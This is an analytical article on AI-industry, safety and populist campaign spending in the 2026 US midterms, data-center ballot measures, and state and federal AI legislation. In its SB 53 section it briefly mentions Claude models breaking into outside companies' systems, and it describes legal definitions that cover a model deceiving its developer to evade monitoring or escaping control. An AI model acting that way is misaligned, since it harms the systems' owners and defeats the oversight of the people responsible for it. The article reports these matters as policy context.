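Andrew Ng favors a federal law that would override state AI rules. In 2026 the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who might vote for such a law. Safety advocates, with money from Anthropic and its employees, supported candidates who favored rules for frontier models, and populists attacked candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters opposed data centers in almost every local referendum on them. Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory.

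### Who paid for the campaigns

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation of AI and a single national set of rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least as much. The network has one super PAC that supports Democrats, Think Big, and one that supports Republicans, American Mission. In July, the tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, showed $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs, well below the $140 million the network had claimed in the spring. The rest may have been pledges or money held by its nonprofit arm.

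Public First began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for frontier developers. It also has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the group's lead super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

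The populists have two groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which mostly spend money against candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage says they aim to make the AI industry's money toxic and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

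By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million on federal candidates. Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker of federal filings, attributes $27.9 million to the industry's side and $44.4 million to the safety and populist groups. Supporters of stronger rules therefore outspent the industry's side by more than half, though much of their money also came from an AI company. White's tracker shows a higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, even though it dates from a few days earlier, so the two trackers evidently count different groups. Both totals predate the PAC reports due by December 3, which cover the last weeks of the campaign.

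These totals leave out a lot of political money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Some of it went to state races, some paid for advertising that didn't mention a candidate, and some had not been spent.

### Alex Bores and the costliest primary

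Almost a third of the spending went into one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on transparency for frontier developers. When he announced his run for Congress in October 2025, supporters posted long appeals on a forum popular with safety advocates, and he raised $1.2 million in a day. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* described this as possibly the most any House candidate had raised so quickly. About three-quarters of his donations came from outside New York, many of them from wealthy safety advocates. His platform included independent safety tests, talks with China and a kill switch for AI development that turned catastrophic.

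Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The attacks criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, and had little to do with AI safety. Bores says he quit over those contracts. Leading the Future attacked him over Palantir even though one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the company.

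In June Alex Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who had campaigned on AI safety. The industry had beaten the candidate it most wanted to beat, but the winner also wanted AI rules. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* had predicted in February that if Bores lost, other Democrats would become more afraid of regulating AI, but they seem to have become less afraid. *The AI Election* (2026), a count by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, found Democratic advertising about the power of technology companies in 136 races for Congress and governor. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Most of the new ads linked data centers and technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington.

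The industry's network became more cautious after June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed federal filings and found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge thinks the New York primary forced the industry to become less visible. Bores said the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." That month Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

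### Safety money against the left's candidates

In New York, safety advocates faced the industry. In two other Democratic primaries, they faced the populist left.

In March, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly defeated Nida Allam, a county commissioner backed by Bernie Sanders. Transformer reported that week that Public First's Democratic arm had spent $1.62 million to help Foushee. The money could have decided such a close race, though nobody can show that it did. Allam's supporters also had a reason to be suspicious of such help. When Foushee first beat Allam, in 2022, she had about $1 million in support from a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud.

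In San Francisco, Public First supported Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, for Nancy Pelosi's seat. One of his rivals was Saikat Chakrabarti, formerly Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff. In February, Chakrabarti publicly asked why Anthropic had released its latest model if the company was so much more concerned about alignment than others. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this might be the first time a politician had made a campaign issue of how companies govern frontier AI. He saw the question as an attempt to get to the left of Wiener on AI safety. Wiener won the seat in November.

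Chakrabarti judged the company that funds the safety advocates by the advocates' own standard. Unlike many writers on the left, he didn't call extinction risk a distraction. A candidate can argue this way and still want stricter rules for frontier models than Wiener does, so the two sides in San Francisco were closer on policy than their donors were.

### Why the left objects to Anthropic's money

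Some of the objection concerns the route the money takes. Federal contractors cannot legally give to super PACs, so Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. But Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in one quarter. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor. Other donors may have supplied the $10 million, but voters cannot check, and a large gift restricted to other purposes still frees other money for elections.

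A more basic objection is that Anthropic would have to obey the rules it is paying to influence. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen among a small number of AI donors that share an interest in how the government regulates them. AI populists care most about who controls AI, so they see a legislator who owes a seat to Anthropic as a bad sign, even if the legislator votes for mandatory safety tests. One reader who thanked Transformer for its spending tracker made no exception for pro-safety PACs when proposing to make "these PACs as toxic as AIPAC," the pro-Israel lobby that many progressives oppose.

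Anthropic's other business and political choices made this worse. In the week of the North Carolina primary, the *Washington Post* reported that the American military was using Claude as it selected targets in Iran. Public First's early spending also helped Republicans. It supported Marsha Blackburn, whose reversal had sunk the ban on state AI laws, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants tighter controls on chip exports. These choices were sensible for a group that wanted allies in both parties, but to a Democrat trying to win the Senate, they looked like help for the other side. An ad also attacked Ricketts for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

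Safety advocates can reply that without Anthropic's money, Leading the Future would have been the only large AI spender in these races. The populists have ties to the industry too, since Guardrails Alliance takes donations from people who work at AI companies. They would presumably say that taking money from employees who want their company restrained is different from taking it from the company, though Amodei's million dollars doesn't fit neatly into either category.

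### The November results

Gage reports that Leading the Future entered three competitive general election races and lost all of them. It spent the most on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, with estimates ranging from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." The network won mostly in safe seats and ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

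The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Wiener in San Francisco, Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Except for Ricketts, the Republicans it backed lost, in two Texas districts, one in Alabama and one in Florida. Safety advocates had hoped to build support in both parties, but they will start the new Congress with more allies among Democrats than Republicans.

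All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost, so the populists could claim a perfect record, which Gage counts as 11 for 11. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 defeats involved ten people, nine of them Republicans.

The table lists some of the races in which these groups spent money. It draws on Gage and on White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

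| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance against her in the fall | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
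| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| California, 34th district | Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

In Florida's 25th district, the two networks reversed their usual party preferences. The industry's network supported the Democrat, who won, and the safety network supported the Republican.

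The Texas governorship probably matters more to the industry than any seat in Congress. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data center capacity planned for 2028. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, unexpectedly defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium on data center construction until the legislature deals with water, electricity, air quality and property rights. But Abbott had himself paused approvals in August, so both candidates had backed some form of delay.

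Some winners combined populism with the safety advocates' warnings. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said Silicon Valley's titans warn that their own technology risks human extinction while they "dig bunkers for themselves." Despite anger at billionaires, a California proposal to tax their wealth appeared to be heading for defeat the same night, after a well-funded campaign against it that included Governor Gavin Newsom.

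### Voting directly on data centers

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, nearly half of them in Ohio, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. It would also have covered other kinds of development, so its defeat may not reflect support for data centers.

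These results are better evidence of opinion than the candidates' victories, because a ballot measure has no party label. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said that in the places that restricted data centers "you don't see much of a difference between Democrats and Republicans." But the 41 communities are not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when a project has made enough people angry.

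None of the measures was about whether companies should test their models before release. Safety advocates can cite the 40 victories as proof that voters will oppose AI companies, but not as support for any particular rule on frontier models.

### One percent and 56 percent

Two polls of people who voted in November seem to contradict each other. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a *Newsweek* event that in his firm's poll "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." According to Gage, NBC's exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a version from *Time* in which the 56% called AI centers a "major" factor in their votes for Congress.

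As Buchanan describes it, Cygnal's poll had voters choose one top issue, so the shares had to add up to about 100%, while NBC's let them call several issues important. If ten people all considered both prices and AI major factors but cared slightly more about prices, AI would score 100% in NBC's kind of poll and zero in Cygnal's. If both polls describe the same electorate, only about one in 56 of the people who called AI a crucial or major factor would have put it first.

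As with Gallup's question about national problems, polls can record concern about AI as concern about something else. A voter who thinks a data center has raised her electricity bill may tell Cygnal that the cost of living drove her vote and tell NBC that data centers were a major factor. NBC's wording makes this more likely because it combines AI and data centers in one question. Neither figure measures how many people were thinking about jobs, chatbots or extinction.

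Some news reports claimed more than the poll showed. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centers "a top issue," which sounds like a ranking. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* that most Americans considered opposition to data centers a driving issue. But the 56% figure doesn't measure opposition. A person who votes for a candidate because a data center would bring construction jobs also considers data centers a factor. There were probably few such voters, since CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed a data center in their community.

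Cygnal's 1% agrees with Gallup's monthly figures, but there are signs that AI is rising among lower-ranked issues. In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which had people choose between issues, ranked AI 30th of 40 in importance. But AI was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. Democrats also seem to have gained an advantage they lacked in the spring, when NBC found voters evenly split over which party would handle AI better. An exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point lead on data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, voters may have preferred Democrats on most issues that month.

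An issue can be worth campaigning on even if it is no voter's first concern. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Candidates could therefore mention AI to show whose side they were on. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing involving AI. That mood helps a challenger, but a new member of Congress can learn little from it about what an AI law should contain.

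### What the win rates can't show

A super PAC can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. In the March primaries, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, two Trump-endorsed Texans who won without runoffs. Public First backed candidates in closer races, and all three of its Texas candidates went to runoffs. Transformer observed that Public First was giving up the chance to boast about easy wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same tactic of backing likely winners at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that the AI networks modeled themselves on. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

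The ads were rarely a test of voters' opinions on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate who had "fought back against MAGA," while in Texas an ad promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior." How voters responded to either ad doesn't show what they thought about preemption.

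Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which made the networks' November records even harder to interpret. The summaries by Gage and White name 16 Republicans whom the industry, safety or populist networks supported or attacked in contested races, and 15 of them lost. Someone who guessed that every Republican would lose would have had almost as good a record as the populists and a much better one than either of the other networks. Gomez's defeat in Los Angeles is the populist result that a Democratic wave can't explain, but many things can decide a single race.

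Other popular statistics have the same flaw. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose were AI boosters. That is meaningful only if boosters were a much smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats, and they may not have been, because Republicans in Congress leaned toward supporting data centers on average. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, speaking for the industry's side, said that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data center bans won more often than those who supported bans, and that an "anti-Trump wave" was not an "anti-tech mandate." He may be right about the wave, but the candidates who opposed bans may have been running in easier states.

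A better test would compare changes in the vote between districts where Guardrails Alliance attacked a Republican and districts it ignored, matched on incumbency, campaign money and past results. If Democrats gained nine points in the first group and eight in the second, the ads were worth about a point at most. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff 2026) takes a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey as a sign that data centers mattered. The same method could test that claim. If data centers did matter, Democrats should have gained more near disputed ones than in otherwise similar places.

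A campaign could better measure whether its ads change votes by choosing at random where to run them. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. AI money is therefore most likely to have mattered in primaries like Foushee's, where safety advocates and populists were on opposite sides.

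## Which AI laws public hostility has helped to pass, weaken or block

The number of Americans who worry about an AI harm is a poor predictor of whether there is a law against it. In March 2026, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but California's governor had vetoed the state's best-known bill on AI at work five months earlier. Three state legislatures have passed bills on catastrophic risk, even though it tends to come last when people rank their concerns about AI.

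The table sorts some of the main measures of 2025 and 2026 by the harm they address. It is far from complete, since California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

| Harm | Measure | Introduced by | Main supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 53, California | Scott Wiener | Safety groups, Anthropic, unions, child-safety groups | Signed September 29, 2025 |
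| Frontier models | RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes | Safety groups, parents | Signed December 19, 2025, on condition of a rewrite; amended March 27, 2026 |
| Frontier models | Executive order on testing | White House | Senior officials, populist right | Signed June 2026; voluntary |
| Frontier models | Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Some safety advocates | Draft released June 4, 2026 |
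| Children | SB 243, California | Steve Padilla | Bereaved parents | Signed October 13, 2025 |
| Children | AB 1064, California | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Common Sense Media | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |
| Children | Thirteen California laws | Various legislators | Parents | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| Children | GUARD Act | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Bereaved parents | Introduced October 2025 |
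| Deepfakes | Take It Down Act | Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar | Victims, Melania Trump, technology companies | Signed May 19, 2025 |
| Likeness | Synthetic performer law, New York | Michael Gianaris, Linda Rosenthal | SAG-AFTRA | Signed December 11, 2025 |
| Jobs | SB 7, California | Jerry McNerney | California Labor Federation | Vetoed October 13, 2025 |

AI laws pass most easily when the victim is easy to picture and most of the burden falls on someone other than the AI developer. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. Large technology companies supported it, which was easy for them because it places no requirements on the people who train models. New York's performer law requires advertisers to disclose when an actor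 in an ad is computer-generated.

Rules about AI at work face a wider set of opponents. California's SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or fire people, which worried businesses outside the AI industry. Newsom vetoed it as too broad. Proposals in Washington have been more ambitious. By June 2026 Bernie Sanders had proposed taking half the stock of the major AI companies for a public fund, and other Democrats wanted levies on AI use or on technology companies to help displaced workers. None of these proposals had much chance of passing a Republican Congress.

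### What California's SB 53 requires

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. They reported in June 2025, and State Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their advice. Newsom called the bill a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, decide whether a model is too dangerous, and protect the model from theft. The framework must also cover unreleased models that they use internally. When they release a model, they must summarize their risk assessments and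 disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

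SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company can comply by writing an undemanding one and following it. If a company publishes strict rules and then ignores them, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report that their company has broken it. Outsiders can check a company's behavior against its published promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars, Transformer reported.

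Developers have to report only some accidents. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident," or 24 hours to tell the appropriate authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so it probably didn't have to report the break-ins.

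### What the industry removed from SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), written two days before the legislative session ended, lists the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns." They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, although the governor's experts had emphasized outside evaluation. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who finds something alarming is less protected than an employee.

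The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still refused to support the bill. They argued that it should regulate models based on their risk rather than their developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. Newsom's experts had made the same point. However, that argument supports covering more companies, while the amendments reduced the number covered.

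More than 50 organizations registered their support. They included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the state labor federation, the iron workers, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy. The coalition was broad, but SAG-AFTRA, which had campaigned for SB 1047, isn't on the committee's list. There is no sign of a crowd like the one that came to Sacramento for the artists' copyright bill, AB 412.

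SB 53 needed less active support than AB 412 because it had fewer determined opponents. Anthropic supported it, partly because the law would stop competitors from abandoning safety practices that Anthropic already followed. The governor had commissioned the report that the bill was based on, and legislators had removed the provisions the industry most disliked. The unions and parents' groups may have helped persuade Democrats that the bill was respectable, but there is little evidence that public pressure helped it pass.

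SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Opponents of data centers have won most often at the local level.

### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces its central section. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also could not have released a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Advocates had wanted such a ban since SB 1047.

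On December 9, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a version of the RAISE Act with all of their text crossed out. Issie Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that the replacement came almost word for word from SB 53. Hochul signed the bill ten days later after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, which she signed in March. The final text, New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, restores some of what she had cut.

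| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Release of a model that fails its tests | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
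| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | None | None | Yes, paid for by developers |

The new office, in New York's Department of Financial Services, may matter more than the lost penalties. It can write rules, which SB 53 gives California's officials little power to do. Developers have to register with it every two years, and from 2028 it will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. Department staff are used to supervising reluctant banks. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is too early to know how the office will use its powers.

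The incident definitions are the same as California's, however. A shorter deadline is little help if a break-in never counts as an incident.

Hochul gave a technical reason for the changes, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment points out that closely matching California's law has also spared developers the conflicting state rules that supporters of preemption predicted.

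The industry was also applying pressure. David Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for Hochul in the weeks before the rewrite, while a group aligned with Andreessen Horowitz texted New Yorkers against the bill. Leading the Future released an ad attacking the bill's author, Alex Bores, that same week. One person who had seen the rewrite told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul's office said donations did not affect her decisions.

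The bill's supporters also raised money for Hochul, with a fundraiser held by Bores bringing in $250,000. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the bill's original wording to that of California's SB 53, so Hochul went further than one of the main lobbies asked. Dayen, however, cites a Tech:NYC representative who wanted the bill to look more like California's. Both accounts may be true of different clauses. Caitlin Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to both industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. That fits the final bill, which lost its ban but kept its 72-hour reporting deadline.

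Hochul signed the law on computer-generated performers on December 11, two days after sending her rewrite. Newsom did something similar in 2024, when he signed the actors' bills and then vetoed SB 1047.

### Popular in polls, quiet in the capitols

In June 2025, a Beacon Research survey found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act and 8% opposed it. Shelter, who works for the firm, called this a "political opportunity" for Governor Hochul in *NEW POLL* (2025). Few of the 84% had probably heard of the bill before somebody described it to them. They could approve of testing for disasters without noticing, six months later, that the governor had removed the penalty for failing the tests.

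The most visible public support came from parents. In a letter to Hochul, more than 150 New York parents asked her to sign the bill exactly as the legislature had passed it. Some had lost children after harms they blamed on chatbots or social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organized the letter with ParentsTogether and published it.

The letter gave "an AI model that encourages self-harm in minors" as an example of a failure that would keep a system off the market. This overstated the RAISE Act, which concerned harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributed to one child's death would not have met that definition. The parents had good reason to want a rule covering such chatbots, and the organizers should have told them that the bill didn't contain one.

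Hochul made her changes despite the parents' letter. The parents may still have helped get the bill signed, because their letter would have made a veto look worse, and she signed soon after Trump had ordered action against states that regulate AI. But no evidence connects the parents with the clauses that legislators won back.

Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* describes a petition against preemption that had about 400 times as many signers as the parents' letter. As in the Senate, it was easier to unite people against a ban on state AI laws than behind one particular rule.

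Massachusetts may be the next state where public hostility affects an AI law. In a July 2026 poll, 82% of voters there thought that without regulation, AI would probably create serious risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, according to MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*. Legislators were then considering a bill on frontier AI. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, told GBH that people feel "a little powerless" and want to act through their representatives (*Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations*, 2026). If they do act, some of them would be expected to attend the hearings.

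### Why child safety moves faster

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Maria and Matthew Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both families said a chatbot had encouraged their child, and they also took their cases to legislators.

Seven weeks after the Raines sued, Newsom signed SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots that had been pending since the start of the year. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images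 for them. New York had already adopted a simpler rule through its 2025 budget, which requires a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and regular reminders for users of any age.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, another bill the parents wanted, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably harm them in certain ways. He said it might amount to a complete ban for minors. As with SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, the bill that failed was the one that required a company to prove its product safe before offering it.

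Children's advocates soon won more legislation. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed 13 laws to protect children from technology (Jocelyn Wiener, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, CalMatters, 2026). They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026) and penalties for companies that harm children (*New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, Education Week, 2026). Maria Raine attended the signing with a photograph of her son. She sat beside Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose copyright bill for artists had died in committee four weeks earlier.

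New York's legislature has also passed a stricter bill on children and chatbots. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, thanked the state's attorney general and parents for a year's work on it and urged Hochul to sign it. In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages.

A parent can tell legislators what a chatbot said to a child, and a company that opposes the resulting bill has to do so in front of that parent. Safety advocates have no comparable witness, because nobody has yet lost a relative to the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes. If the law's supporters are right about the danger, waiting for such a witness would defeat its purpose.

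### Can frontier rules reuse the children's laws?

Transformer published an article in November 2025 on why pressure over children's safety might also help with frontier risks. Liability looks like the most useful tool these laws create. SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 53 leaves penalties to the attorney general, and the RAISE Act explicitly gives individuals no right to sue.

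The parents' own lawsuits may go further than either. In May 2025 a federal judge let Garcia pursue Character.AI under product liability law, which covers defective cars and drugs, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. The company agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. If other courts agree with it, someone injured by a cyberattack carried out by a frontier model could make a similar argument against the model's developer.

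Reporting rules for companion chatbots are less useful for addressing catastrophic risks. From July 2027, companion chatbot companies must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Those numbers don't measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the officials who read them have no reason to know whether it could.

Less than a year after California dropped audits from SB 53, safety advocates got them through the Illinois legislature, without needing a child-safety law to introduce the idea. The Illinois bill, SB 315, requires outside auditors to check whether frontier developers follow their own frameworks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* treats SB 315 as the standard for a federal law to beat.

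There is little evidence that children's bills draw attention away from frontier bills. California and New York, the first two states to enact frontier laws, also adopted chatbot rules in the same year. But a governor can use a popular law as cover for weakening a less familiar one. When reporters asked about the RAISE Act rewrite, Hochul's spokesperson replied that New York was leading with laws "to protect children, families, and consumers," without explaining why a company should be free to release a model that fails its safety tests.

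### The controls of June 2026

The Trump administration took the strictest American action against a frontier model so far, and that action did not depend on a popular campaign. In early June 2026, Trump signed the executive order on voluntary testing that he had dropped the week before. The order also sought early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order over David Sacks's objections.

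Officials were concerned about what the newest models could do to computer systems. According to the policy analyst Dave Kasten, Anthropic had been using one of them, Mythos, internally for about a month before the government learned of it. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the same model for offensive operations. Officials who had seen a model work as a weapon had reason to worry that others might want it, regardless of public opinion.

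On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, as Lawfare recounted in October. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Commerce Department's action went much further than SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which give officials no power to take a model off the market, even temporarily.

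Populists may have had some influence. Wiles, who ran Trump's 2024 campaign, presumably noticed their May letter asking for mandatory tests. But the order stayed voluntary, and the withdrawal concerned security powers that none of the populists controlled.

Safety advocates could conclude that they should spend less time on rallies and more on the people who brief the national cyber director, but officials could undo whatever this wins, as they have before. They imposed the June controls without a vote and lifted the main one in under three weeks. Secrecy also makes such rules hard for voters to defend, because they can't read them. Dean Ball, who opposed the order, complained that the administration was classifying the details of how the testing would work.

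### The Great American AI Act

A draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same week would write AI model testing into law. The publication Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill yet. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, $100 million a year and the job of licensing private auditors. Those auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, not only whether the company had kept its own promises.

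The draft did not oblige companies to act on an auditor's advice, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the introduced version would. If so, a company could no longer satisfy the law with a weak framework, because the auditor could demand a better one. The industry would resist giving evaluators a veto, judging by OpenAI's own proposal that week. The company accepted mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but said the evaluators should not be able to "approve or block deployments."

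The three-year freeze on state laws about AI development divided safety advocates. Anton Leicht thought it was a concession worth making, because the federal government needs to start building expertise and a better bill might take years. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the freeze.

The preemption clause might also have blocked some state child safety laws. Safety advocates who wanted the deal would therefore have had to abandon the allies who helped them defeat the ban on state laws in 2025.

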